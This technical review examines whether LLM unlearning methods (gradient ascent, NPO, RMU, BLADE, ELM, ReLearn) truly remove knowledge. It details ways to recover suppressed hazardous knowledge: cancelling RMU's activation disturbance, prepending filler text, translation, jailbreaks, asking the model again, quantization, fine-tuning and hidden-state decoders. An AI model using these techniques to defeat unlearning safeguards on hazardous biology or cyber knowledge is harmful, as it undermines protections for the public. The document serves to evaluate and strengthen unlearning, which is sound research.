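Gradient ascent also does harm through the way it changes the scores of individual tokens. A model gives each possible next token v a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities p(v). If a gradient ascent step of size η acted directly on the scores, it would lower the score of the forgotten token y by η(1 − p(y)) and raise the score of every other token v by η·p(v). When y has a probability of 0.8, its score falls by 0.2η. When its probability is down to 0.01, its score falls by 0.99η. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest against tokens that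 the model has already stopped producing. The largest increase goes to the alternative that is already most likely. If that is a line break or a word like "the" at one position after another, the output becomes a string of repeats.

Real training changes weights, and the same weights serve everything the model writes, so the damage spreads. Gradient difference tries to contain it by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

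log p(y_f | x_f) − λ · log p(y_r | x_r).

The letters f and r mark examples from the forget set and the retain set, and λ is the weight of the retain term. Because the forget term can decrease without limit while the retain term cannot fall below zero, training can keep lowering the total loss even as the model gets worse on the retain set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the push down. *Negative Preference Optimization* derives it from DPO by dropping the preferred reply, which leaves only the answer to avoid. With p₀, as in DPO, for the original model's probability, the loss is

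(2/β) · log( 1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β ).

This loss cannot go below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight,

w = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β), where ρ = p/p₀.

The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Suppose each token's probability in a 20-token answer has fallen to a third of its old value, so that ρ is about 3 in 10 billion. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the weight is still 0.2. At β = 0.9, which *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses, it is almost zero. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

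Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran all three methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, making ten passes over forget sets of different sizes. The table gives accuracy, from 0 to 1, on material the model should keep.

| Method | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.597 | 0.599 | 0.591 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.596 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | 0.581 | 0.453 | 0.435 |
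| NPO | 0.596 | 0.454 | 0.393 |

Gradient ascent did no visible harm with a forget set of 40 questions but destroyed the model with 200, because a larger forget set also means more training steps. NPO ran at three times the learning rate of the other two methods, so it probably does even less damage relative to them than the table shows.

### RMU

RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP benchmark, works on activations in a middle layer. Its loss is

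average over forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the frozen original model's activation on the same text. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training. The constant c sets the target vector's length, and α sets the weight of the retain term. For Zephyr-7B, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and trains three layers for 500 steps.

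LUNAR adds a vector to the existing activation, whereas RMU trains the model to replace the activation with a fixed vector. After perfect training, the later layers would receive the same input for every forget-set token. Huu-Tien and colleagues work out that the next word would then hardly depend on the words before it. Consistent with this, when they had the model generate 30 tokens in response to each of 3,260 WMDP questions, the highest raw token scores were generally lower after RMU than before, a sign of low confidence.

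They also found that RMU with c = 6.5 works in layers 3 to 10 but not in later ones, where the activations are already longer than c. Length therefore matters a good deal, though direction may not. In *Beyond forgetting*, Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a variant that adds its vector to the original activation, as LUNAR does. On Zephyr-7B, a random vector lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%. A vector associated with truthful answers lowered it to 28.2% and raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%.

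A low score therefore doesn't require a random direction. LUNAR's fluent, polite refusals and RMU's gibberish may come from much the same mechanism with different vectors.

### Cancelling RMU's disturbance

If RMU only covers the knowledge with noise, removing the noise should restore the knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), an informal research note based on a few days' work, tested this on Zephyr-7B.

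The note compares the model's activations before and after RMU at the last token of several hazardous prompts. They begin to differ sharply at the input to layer 8, where RMU's loss applies, and their length also jumps there. The difference between the two models' average activations gives a direction that estimates the disturbance RMU adds. The researchers calculated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then ran the RMU model again while removing any component along either direction from its activations.

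The repair made the model's output coherent again. On a question about ARM processors, the RMU model had produced stray words and line breaks, whereas the repaired model sensibly described a compressed instruction format. The repair closed about 71% of the gap between the RMU model and the original on WMDP-Bio, and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions. In Huu-Tien and colleagues' tests of RMU on Zephyr-7B, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8%. Closing 71% of that gap would raise accuracy to about 54%.

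Two directions averaged over some prompts can't plausibly contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the RMU model's weights even though its output looked empty. Finding the directions required the original model, which an outsider may not have. This limits who can use the attack, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the RMU model kept the knowledge.

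The repair did not recover all of the knowledge. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, the original model named one, but the repaired model replied fluently that none was known. The note calls this part "deep" unlearning and suggests a possible cause. RMU changes only the output weights of certain neurons, so neurons that used to contribute biology knowledge may now produce the disturbance instead. Preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive. A better repair might also recover more, since removing two directions is a crude method.

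### Collapse with and without lasting damage

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026; first released in May 2025) looked for the same thing in methods that act on output probabilities. Its six main methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set, NPO with and without that penalty, and training on random labels. The study applied them to Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with forget sets of scientific abstracts, program code and mathematics problems.

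A single unlearning request had little effect on Yi-6B, and one round of fine-tuning mostly reversed that effect. The interesting results, shown below for gradient ascent, came after 100 consecutive requests. The original model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Drift after unlearning | Drift after fine-tuning |
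|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 80.8 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

"Drift" is what Xu and colleagues call mean PCA distance. For each layer, they find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most. They measure how far the average activation moves during unlearning in the plane those directions define, then average this distance over all layers. They also check whether the activations for different inputs remain as similar to one another as before, and measure how sensitive the predictions are to each weight.

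All three models look ruined after unlearning, but the drift distinguishes the two that fine-tuning can restore from the one it can't, before any fine-tuning is done. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and spread of the weight changes. A small change near the output can drastically change the word probabilities while leaving the features in earlier layers intact. Large changes in many layers compound and break the features themselves.

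The recovered accuracy in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fine-tuning used the forget set, which contains the lost texts. The arithmetic results are more convincing. At the middle learning rate, unlearning also cut the model's score on grade-school arithmetic problems from 39.6% to zero, and fine-tuning on abstracts and code brought it back to 39.9%. Those texts hardly teach arithmetic, so the ability must have survived unlearning. At the highest learning rate, the arithmetic score stayed at zero after fine-tuning.

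Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a collapsed model on unrelated text. Its forget-set accuracy rose from zero to 65.7%, compared with 79.2% after fine-tuning on the same amount of forget-set text. This shows that much of the model's general skill survived, but it is weaker evidence that specific facts did, because any competent language model can predict a good part of an abstract or a program it has never seen.

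Milder attacks on the same kind of model (paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak, five examples from the forget set, and storing the weights at lower precision) all left accuracy at 0.03% or below, while fine-tuning on the forget set raised it to 78.2%. No prompt will recover knowledge from a model that can't produce sentences, so comparing models only by prompting will tend to make broken models appear to hold less knowledge than fluent ones, even if both hold the same knowledge.

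In another comparison, recovery depended more on the learning rate than on whether the method supplied a coherent answer. At the lowest rate, fine-tuning restored forget-set accuracy to 79.8% for RMU and 77.6% for Alternate Preference Optimization, which trains on plausible substitute answers. At the highest rate, accuracy recovered to only 45.5% and 52.4%, respectively.

Drift values are hard to compare between methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a gradient-ascent model with a drift of 2.6 recovered to 77.2%, while an NPO model with a drift of 1.3 recovered to 43.6%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that precise thresholds are hard to define.

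They found only one method that might have removed knowledge lastingly without general collapse, a version of gradient difference that changes only the most influential weights. In one run, it lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised that accuracy only to 31.5%. However, accuracy on the retain set had also fallen by 14 points, and the fine-tuning data contained nothing from the forget set. In the main experiments, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

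### BLADE: gibberish by design

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues built BLADE to avoid runaway losses. It trains the model to be uncertain about each token of the forget-set text, up to a limit:

average over tokens of max(0, τ · log V − H(p)).

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p is the model's distribution over the next token, and H(p) is its entropy, which is largest when all tokens are equally likely. With τ = 0.7, the loss for a token drops to zero once the entropy reaches 70% of its maximum. Between forgetting steps, BLADE repairs the model with ordinary training on the retain set, and adjusts the weight of the retain term during unlearning.

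Replacing BLADE's own loss with gradient ascent shows how much the limit matters. In a single run on the Harry Potter books, the score for knowledge the model should keep fell from 0.658 to 0.060. With NPO as the loss, the score was 0.662, but the model still reproduced nearly all of the memorised passages.

The limit protects the rest of the model, but answers about the forget set are still unreadable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 70% of the maximum entropy is as uncertain as choosing among about 1,400 equally likely tokens, which is too uncertain to produce coherent sentences. When asked about an invented author, BLADE's model began its answer with "yourselvesilden". When asked which character was arrested for a murder, it answered "197".

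Toufikuzzaman and colleagues defend this as intended behaviour. They describe the model as "genuinely uncertain rather than confidently wrong", and note that it still writes coherently about everything else. They argue that when the information is private or dangerous, a plausible false answer may mislead people, while people can tell from obvious nonsense that the knowledge is absent. A developer could also replace the nonsense with "I don't know" after the model produces it.

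The point about misleading answers is fair. But under the last suggestion, the same weights would be behind gibberish in one product and a fluent refusal in another, which undermines any inference from the text to the weights. BLADE's model also doesn't behave like one that never learned the facts. On the smallest TOFU forget set, the reference model gave the true answers an average probability of 0.166, while BLADE's model gave them 0.002. Yet the paper's combined score for forgetting and retention is higher for BLADE (0.808) than for the reference model (0.655).

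BLADE also leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small add-on matrices. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this as an advantage, because switching the add-on off restores the original model. The knowledge is therefore certainly still available to anyone who has the two parts separately. Merging the add-on into the weights prevents this simple recovery but does not necessarily remove the knowledge.

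BLADE also did badly in a relearning attack. After one pass of fine-tuning on the TOFU forget set, its combined score fell by an average of 69% across two model sizes and three forget sets, compared with 61% for PDU, a rival method. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that training moves the model just far enough to hide the forget set at the level of tokens. Their attack used one random seed and trained the model on the same answers used to test it. A reference model would also learn some of those answers, so the drop does not measure how much BLADE's model still knew.

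### Mistaking damage for forgetting

A tester who distrusts fluent models can make the opposite mistake and assume that a broken model has only forgotten what it was meant to forget. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' largest TOFU test, gradient ascent reduced the probability of the true answers to 0.000 and the word overlap with them to 0.001. Jailbreak prompts succeeded 0% of the time against this model, compared with 2.6% for BLADE's. Although the model can't answer any other questions either, it is the best unlearned model in the study by these measures.

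Testing a model on the retain set can show that it is broken in general, but misses damage limited to the forgotten topic. After RMU, Zephyr-7B keeps nearly all of its MMLU accuracy and scores close to guessing on WMDP-Bio. Clean removal would ideally produce the same scores, but cancelling two directions in the activations was enough to restore most of the lost biology score.

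## Recovering knowledge by changing only the prompt

Cancelling RMU's disturbance required access to the model's activations. A prompt test needs much less access, since the tester only asks about the unlearned material in a different way, without changing the weights. If the model produces a specific fact that the prompt didn't contain and nobody could guess, that fact must still be in the weights.

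*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a test using a TOFU question that asks for the full name of a fictional author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. When researchers supplied the opening words of the answer, up to where the name belongs, the unlearned model gave the name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard opening of the answer and left the fact largely intact.

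Writing a question in a different alphabet can be enough to recover unlearned knowledge. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers unlearned an invented author's genre using questions in Hindi spelled with Latin letters. The likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own script. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), indirect questions that chain several facts together often recovered more knowledge than direct ones, for five unlearning methods including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

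A prompt's failure to recover knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because another prompt might have worked. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models TOFU questions in seven languages other than English and measured only 2.95% leakage. Optimised adversarial prompts recovered far more from models unlearned with the same methods.

Successes need checking too, since a prompt can reveal the answer. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) dropped one automatic attack from *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* because its prompts often contained clues or partial answers. Scores on multiple-choice tests can also rise by luck. A guessing model's score on the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a rise of two or three points means little if a tester has tried many prompts and reports the best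 result.

### Irrelevant text before the question

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 families. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP-Bio questions as conversations or poems, remove technical terms or replace them with variables, and translate the questions into other languages. They also put irrelevant filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before the unchanged questions. The Hindi filler is a placeholder passage of the kind designers use in page layouts, and it contains no biology.

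The Hindi filler raised the accuracy of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%, so the filler recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. English and Latin filler each raised it to about 40%. Translating the question itself into Hindi left accuracy at about 29%, so Hindi alone doesn't explain the effect.

No other method showed a comparable change. These results are for versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with general knowledge checked on a 100-question subset of MMLU.

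| Method | Original questions (%) | With Hindi filler (%) | Best of ten prompt changes (%) | MMLU subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.0 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| PullBack & proJect | 32.3 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 61.2 |
| Representation Rerouting | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 27.1 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
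| Gradient difference | 27.4 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 45.6 |
| Representation Noising | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 37.2 |

This is the most direct evidence for the suspicion about fluent methods. The filler can't have supplied any answers, so the recovered knowledge must have come from the weights. In this set of runs, the filler added 18 to 25 points to each of five ELM models built on four different base models, so the effect isn't specific to one model.

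The result also illustrates that a failed search is weak evidence that knowledge is gone. Gandikota and colleagues searched automatically for a string that would make their ELM model discuss the erased subject, and found none. Their target was harder, because the model had to write about the subject rather than just choose an answer letter. Still, ordinary placeholder text recovered most of what the model had seemed to lose.

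Nobody has established why the filler works. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits Hindi text into tokens might disrupt the learned suppression. The filler may also make the prompt look less like the passages on which ELM trained the model to imitate a less expert writer.

It is also unclear whether ELM's fluency training is the cause. Of the eight methods as described so far, only ELM includes a loss for fluent text, but it differs from the others in many other ways, such as which layers it changes. Jang and colleagues did not try the filler on an ELM model trained without the fluency loss.

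### Replies in the wrong format

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on how the tester scores replies that aren't one of the four letters. Jang and colleagues count a reply as valid only if the model's next token is exactly A, B, C or D. About 40% of the RMU model's replies were valid, and about 40% of those were correct. For the ELM model, about 90% were valid, and about 30% of those were correct.

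The two methods can therefore swap places depending on the scoring rule. This table applies three rules to those rounded figures.

| Treatment of invalid replies | RMU accuracy (%) | ELM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 16 | 27 |
| Count them as guesses, worth 25% each | 31 | 29.5 |
| Leave them out | 40 | 30 |

Jang and colleagues' main output score counts invalid replies as guesses, which makes the two methods look equally good at forgetting. This rule can overstate forgetting when a method damages the model's output, because a garbled reply is scored as if the model had no knowledge. A model that could still pick the right option 60% of the time but wrote gibberish in reply to every question would score 25%, the same as a model that knew nothing.

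To check the assumption, Jang and colleagues compared the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives the four letters, and counted the highest-scoring letter as its answer, regardless of what it wrote. That letter was correct on 38.9% of the questions where RMU's reply was valid, but on only 25.2% of those where it was invalid, which is no better than guessing. Counting RMU's invalid replies as guesses was about right in this case. Across methods, logit accuracy closely tracked output accuracy, and Jang and colleagues conclude that the format of the models' answers generally does not hide knowledge.

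That conclusion applies only to the last step of the computation. The logits come out of the final layer, after RMU's disturbance has passed through all the layers in between, so a fact can survive in the weights without affecting the logits. In fact, cancelling the disturbance had restored most of the lost accuracy on these questions. Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust knowledge removal, but their results only show that it is robust to the prompts they tried.

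RMU's 40% accuracy on valid replies is well above chance, but we can't assume the model would be as accurate on the other questions. The questions it answered normally may have been easier, or its training may not have taught it to recognise them as hazardous.

The format problem had already affected earlier work. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and LLMU. Its version of LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Doshi and Stickland looked for unlearned models that scored below 20% on the forgotten subject and still did reasonably well on general tests. Guessing scores 25%, and they counted failures to answer as wrong, so a model will usually get below 20% only if it often fails to answer.

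They then rephrased or translated the questions, or put five solved questions on another subject before them, and reported gains of up to 1,750%. The largest gain came from translating cybersecurity questions into Farsi for an LLMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which raised accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%, still worse than guessing. When this model gave a valid answer to the untranslated questions, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model. The translation probably made the model answer more often without making it more knowledgeable.

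Some of Doshi and Stickland's results are better evidence of hidden knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, translation into Hindi raised the same kind of model's score from 3.0% to 37.4%, well above chance. The LLMU version of Zephyr-7B gave valid answers to only about 27% of the original questions, but 69% of those answers were right, compared with 67% for the original model. Unlearning had badly damaged this model, raising its perplexity on ordinary web text from 7.9 to about 30,000. Doshi and Stickland concluded that unlearning teaches a model a filter that stops it from answering, which fits this case well. In Jang and colleagues' later tests of RMU and ELM, adding five solved examples to the prompt recovered nothing.

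### ReLearn

*ReLearn* provides evidence against the suspicion that fluent output after unlearning is a sign of hidden knowledge. It trains a model on new answers to the questions whose answers it should forget. A language model first rewrites each question in four ways: by rephrasing it, adding context, adding typing errors, and altering its logic. It then writes a relevant but deliberately vague answer and checks that the answer reveals nothing private. The unlearned model trains on these pairs and on sentences taken from the new answers, mixed with general questions. Additional loss terms keep it close to the original model on the retain set.

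The researchers tested ReLearn on Llama-2-7B-chat, using TOFU and a benchmark of private details about invented people. Three volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them.

| Method | Forgetting | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4.94 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| NPO | 4.82 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| ReLearn | 4.30 | 4.72 | 4.90 |

The researchers then applied a role-play jailbreak and, separately, changed the number format of the weights from float16 to bfloat16, which stores fewer digits. Only the jailbreak changes the prompt, but neither change gives the model information about the forgotten people. They measured the forgetting rate, which is the share of questions on which the model no longer gave the private facts. Under the jailbreak, this rate fell by 5.0% for gradient ascent and 9.1% for NPO, but rose by 6.9% for ReLearn. Under the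 format change, it fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO, and rose by 1.4% for ReLearn.

One example involves the invented address of a man called Sven Eriksson. Asked to complete a sentence about where he lives, the gradient-ascent model repeated the word "at" 128 times. After a change of format that slightly rounded its weights, the same model gave his street, house number and city, showing that the fact had remained intact despite the repetitive output.

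ReLearn's advantage is smaller than these changes suggest, because the methods started from different forgetting rates. In the main results, the rate was 100% for gradient ascent, 99% for NPO and 88% for ReLearn. If the attacks started from those rates and the changes are in percentage points, ReLearn and gradient ascent both ended at about 95% under the jailbreak and about 90% after the change of format, while NPO ended at 90% and 81%. ReLearn, the fluent method, would then have leaked about as much as gradient ascent and less than NPO, which still contradicts the idea that fluent methods must leak more.

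ReLearn's vague answers may also retain part of the truth, since the model that writes them is given the true answer. Its reply about Sven Eriksson correctly placed him in "a prominent European city", although his name alone would suggest this.

The tests leave out the attacks most likely to expose suppression. The researchers did not fine-tune the unlearned models to check whether knowledge returned, or train probes on the models' internal states. They also excluded unlearning methods that act on activations, such as RMU. ReLearn's training included reworded questions, so its success against one more prompt doesn't establish whether the private details are gone.

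### Emphasising keywords

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked at which words of a prompt a model relies on. They delete one token from the prompt and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. For a prompt x, a token xᵢ in it and an answer y, that token's contribution is

C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y),

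where LP is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the prompt's key tokens.

One question, based on BBC news articles, was what pay rise health workers in Scotland accepted from April 2023. The original model answered 6.5%. After unlearning, the model relied less on words such as "rise" and "Scotland", and answered 7%. Across the news questions, unlearned models kept roughly the original focus on such words in 70% of the cases where they still answered correctly, but in only 35% of the cases where they didn't.

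Zhang and colleagues then added an instruction to focus on the key tokens. The table gives the share of apparently forgotten answers that this instruction recovered. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's.

| Method | News (%) | Harry Potter books (%) | WMDP-Bio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 27.7 | 42.9 | 60.3 |
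| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions | 38.7 | 22.5 | 49.3 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 73.1 | 26.5 | 48.6 |
| NPO with a penalty for changed predictions | 69.2 | 28.2 | 39.6 |
| Task vector | 83.3 | 50.0 | 65.2 |
| RMU | 9.5 | 14.3 | 63.4 |

The WMDP-Bio column is weak evidence. The procedure tries different subsets of the key tokens, and if one success is enough, luck can explain many of the correct answers, since three independent guesses among four options include the right one 58% of the time. The news and book questions have open answers, which are much harder to guess. Recovery on those questions shows that gradient ascent, NPO and the task-vector method left many facts in the weights, even though none of these methods trains the model to give fluent replacement answers.

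When Zhang and colleagues trained for longer, some models collapsed and produced nonsense whatever the prompt contained. The prompt's tokens no longer influenced the output of those models, which helps explain why prompts recover nothing from collapsed models.

### Asking again

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested what happens when a user questions the model's first answer. In one test, they only asked the model to reconsider. In another, they told it that its answer was wrong and let it choose again. They also repeated the second test with the first answer barred, leaving three options, so guessing would score 33%. These are the WMDP-Bio results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last two columns cover only the questions that the model first got wrong.

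| Model | First answer correct (%) | Correct after reconsidering (%) | Changed answer when told it was wrong (%) | Correct with first answer barred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 99.8 | 48.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 25.7 | 48.0 | 90.3 | 66.8 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 98.6 | 60.3 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 25.4 | 52.8 | 99.9 | 61.0 |
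| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 17.6 | 36.8 |

A request to reconsider contains no information about biology, yet it roughly doubled the accuracy of most of the gradient-ascent and NPO models. It had much less effect on the Zephyr-7B versions, but these versions still scored between 51% and 62% when their first answer was barred, even though their first answers had looked like guesses. The models may have come to favour one letter regardless of the question, while their ranking of the other options still reflected retained knowledge. Their MMLU scores were also close to chance, at 23% to 30%, so the models were heavily damaged but had kept much of the knowledge they seemed to have lost.

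RMU resisted all three tests. Pan and Wang suspect that this reflects "behavioral rigidity" more than erasure, because the RMU model usually repeated its answer even after being told it was wrong. A model that had only lost the fact could still switch to another option. They found the same pattern with higher learning rates for gradient ascent and NPO, where the prompts recovered less knowledge but the models also almost never changed their answers.

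Rigidity can't fully explain RMU's results, however. Even when their first answer was barred and they had to choose another, the RMU versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B scored only 37% and 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Like the logits in Jang and colleagues' tests, these scores suggest that almost none of the knowledge remaining after RMU reaches the point where the model selects an answer.

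Another of Pan and Wang's tests shows how the disturbance spreads. They asked the RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct five questions on one topic, then gave it MMLU questions in the same conversation. It scored 61% on MMLU after sociology questions but 23% after WMDP-Bio questions, although most of the MMLU questions had nothing to do with hazardous biology. If the model merely lacked the hazardous knowledge, raising the subject should not lower its scores on unrelated questions. RMU's resistance to prompts therefore probably comes largely from a disturbance that the forgotten topic triggers and that lasts for the rest of the conversation.

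## Reading retained knowledge from internal states

RMU resisted nearly every prompt, but a tester who has the weights can look for the answer in the model's activations, also called hidden states, instead of its output. If the prompt gives no hint of the answer, finding it there proves that the weights contain it. Failing to find it is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the answer might appear in the activations under a different prompt.

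### Three ways to read a layer

A linear probe is the simplest tool. In the recipe from *LUMOS* (2026), researchers pair each question once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. They run the model on both texts and record every layer's hidden state h at the last token. For each layer they fit a logistic regression,

p = σ(w·h + b),

which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in h into a probability that the answer is correct. They pick the best layer on one set of questions and report results on another. The reported figure is the average probability over correct answers only, so a probe that rated every answer highly would look excellent. A tester needs the average for wrong answers too.

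The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output matrix to the state of an earlier layer. This matrix normally turns the last layer's state into a score for every token. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used the lens to compare unlearning at different depths. After an edit at layer 30, the lens found the facts targeted for unlearning about as often as before. After edits at layers 9 and 16, recall fell to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi, which the paper treats as confirmation that the knowledge is gone.

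The lens can miss knowledge that the model retains, because it only picks up information in the form that the output matrix uses. Suppose that one number in h is +1 if the training texts dated the WHO to 1948 and −1 if they dated it to 1949, and that the output matrix gives this number no weight. A linear probe could then recover the year perfectly, while the lens would find nothing. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a gap of this kind in Pythia-6.9B. Early in training, a probe could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output matrix expressed it.

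A trained generative decoder replaces the output matrix with a new one for each layer and learns to write out the answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, start from the unlearned model's own matrix and adjust it to minimise

−Σ log P(aₜ | h(q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)),

where q is the question, aₜ is the answer's token number t, and h is the layer's state after the question and the earlier answer tokens. The rest of the model stays frozen. The decoder can produce a name or a date without a list of options. It is still a linear map, but it writes one token at a time, and each correct token can help the frozen model towards the next.

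### Keeping the probe from learning the answer

A probe can learn the answers from its training data. A hidden state in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit practically any right-or-wrong labels for the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, even if the states are random. Testers therefore need separate questions for training and testing. The two sets should also cover independent facts, or the probe may learn an author's nationality from a training question and use it to answer a test question.

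Training and testing a probe on separate questions doesn't rule out every other explanation for its accuracy. Correct answers may be longer or more specific than wrong ones, so testers also train a classifier on the text alone. A probe can also learn to recognise which questions are easier. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested how well hidden states predict whether a model will answer correctly. They improved on the best prediction from the prompt's features by only 2.4 percentage points, less than the variation between test runs.

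*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes another way a probe can mislead. If a question has two options and a model always lies, a probe can find the right answer by detecting which option the model is about to give and selecting the other. One such probe was right 98.5% of the time, but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on lies. Dingeto also repeated the analysis with shuffled labels and measured how well the method scored on questions the model had never been able to answer. A reference model that never saw the facts would be the ideal version of that last control, because any score a probe gets on it must come from guessing or from the probe's training.

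*What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available in a layer, not that the model uses it. Availability is still enough to show that the knowledge is not gone.

### Decoders trained at every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues first prove that output and hidden state can come apart. Suppose that the sensitive fact S shifts the last hidden state by an amount μ along some direction, with random noise of variance τ² on top. If the output matrix turns that shift into an equal increase in every token's score, the probabilities don't change at all. Let ε measure how far the increases are from equal. Then

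information about S in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ),

information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²).

N(μ), the entropy power, measures how widely μ varies. With invented values of ε = 0.01, Var(μ) = 1 and N(μ)/τ² = 15, the output reveals at most 0.00014 bits while the hidden state holds at least 2 bits. The second bound is useful only if μ varies continuously. For a fact with two possible values, N(μ) is zero and so is the bound, although the WHO example shows that the same gap can still occur. The theorem also doesn't show that unlearning creates such a gap, so evidence for that must come from the experiments.

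Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders on 80% of each forget set and tested them on the remaining 20%. They used TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, WMDP-Bio with Zephyr-7B, and MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, with Llama-2-7B. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, NPO, RMU and several NPO variants, though they did not use every method on every benchmark.

MUSE-News includes a question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. Models unlearned with NPO and two of its variants output 2004, 2000 and 2001, but the decoders at layer 28 produced 2005 for all three. The wrong answers are fluent even though none of these methods rewards fluency.

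On TOFU, nearly every unlearning method leaked more knowledge through hidden states than through output. On MUSE-News, decoders recovered a good deal of article text that the models no longer reproduced, and those reading the final layers answered factual questions better than the models did. On WMDP-Bio, a language model graded free-form answers from 1 to 4 for leaked knowledge. Gradient difference, NPO and an NPO variant leaked almost nothing in their output, but the decoders recovered substantial content. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2% against 42.5% for NPO, but the decoders recovered considerably more knowledge from it than from NPO.

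This study shows that unlearning methods without a fluency term leave knowledge that can be read from the model's internal states. It can't show whether methods that train for a fluent replacement hide more knowledge, because none of the existing methods it includes does this.

The size of the leak is uncertain. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not train decoders on a reference model that had never learned the material, so nobody knows how much such a model would seem to leak. A decoder trained on hundreds of biology answers will write about biology, and a grader may give partial credit for that. The TOFU forget set has 20 questions on each of 20 authors. If the split was random, the decoder was trained on about 16 of the questions about each author and tested on the rest. The MUSE-News sets have 100 items each, which leaves 20 for testing, so each item is worth 5 percentage points.

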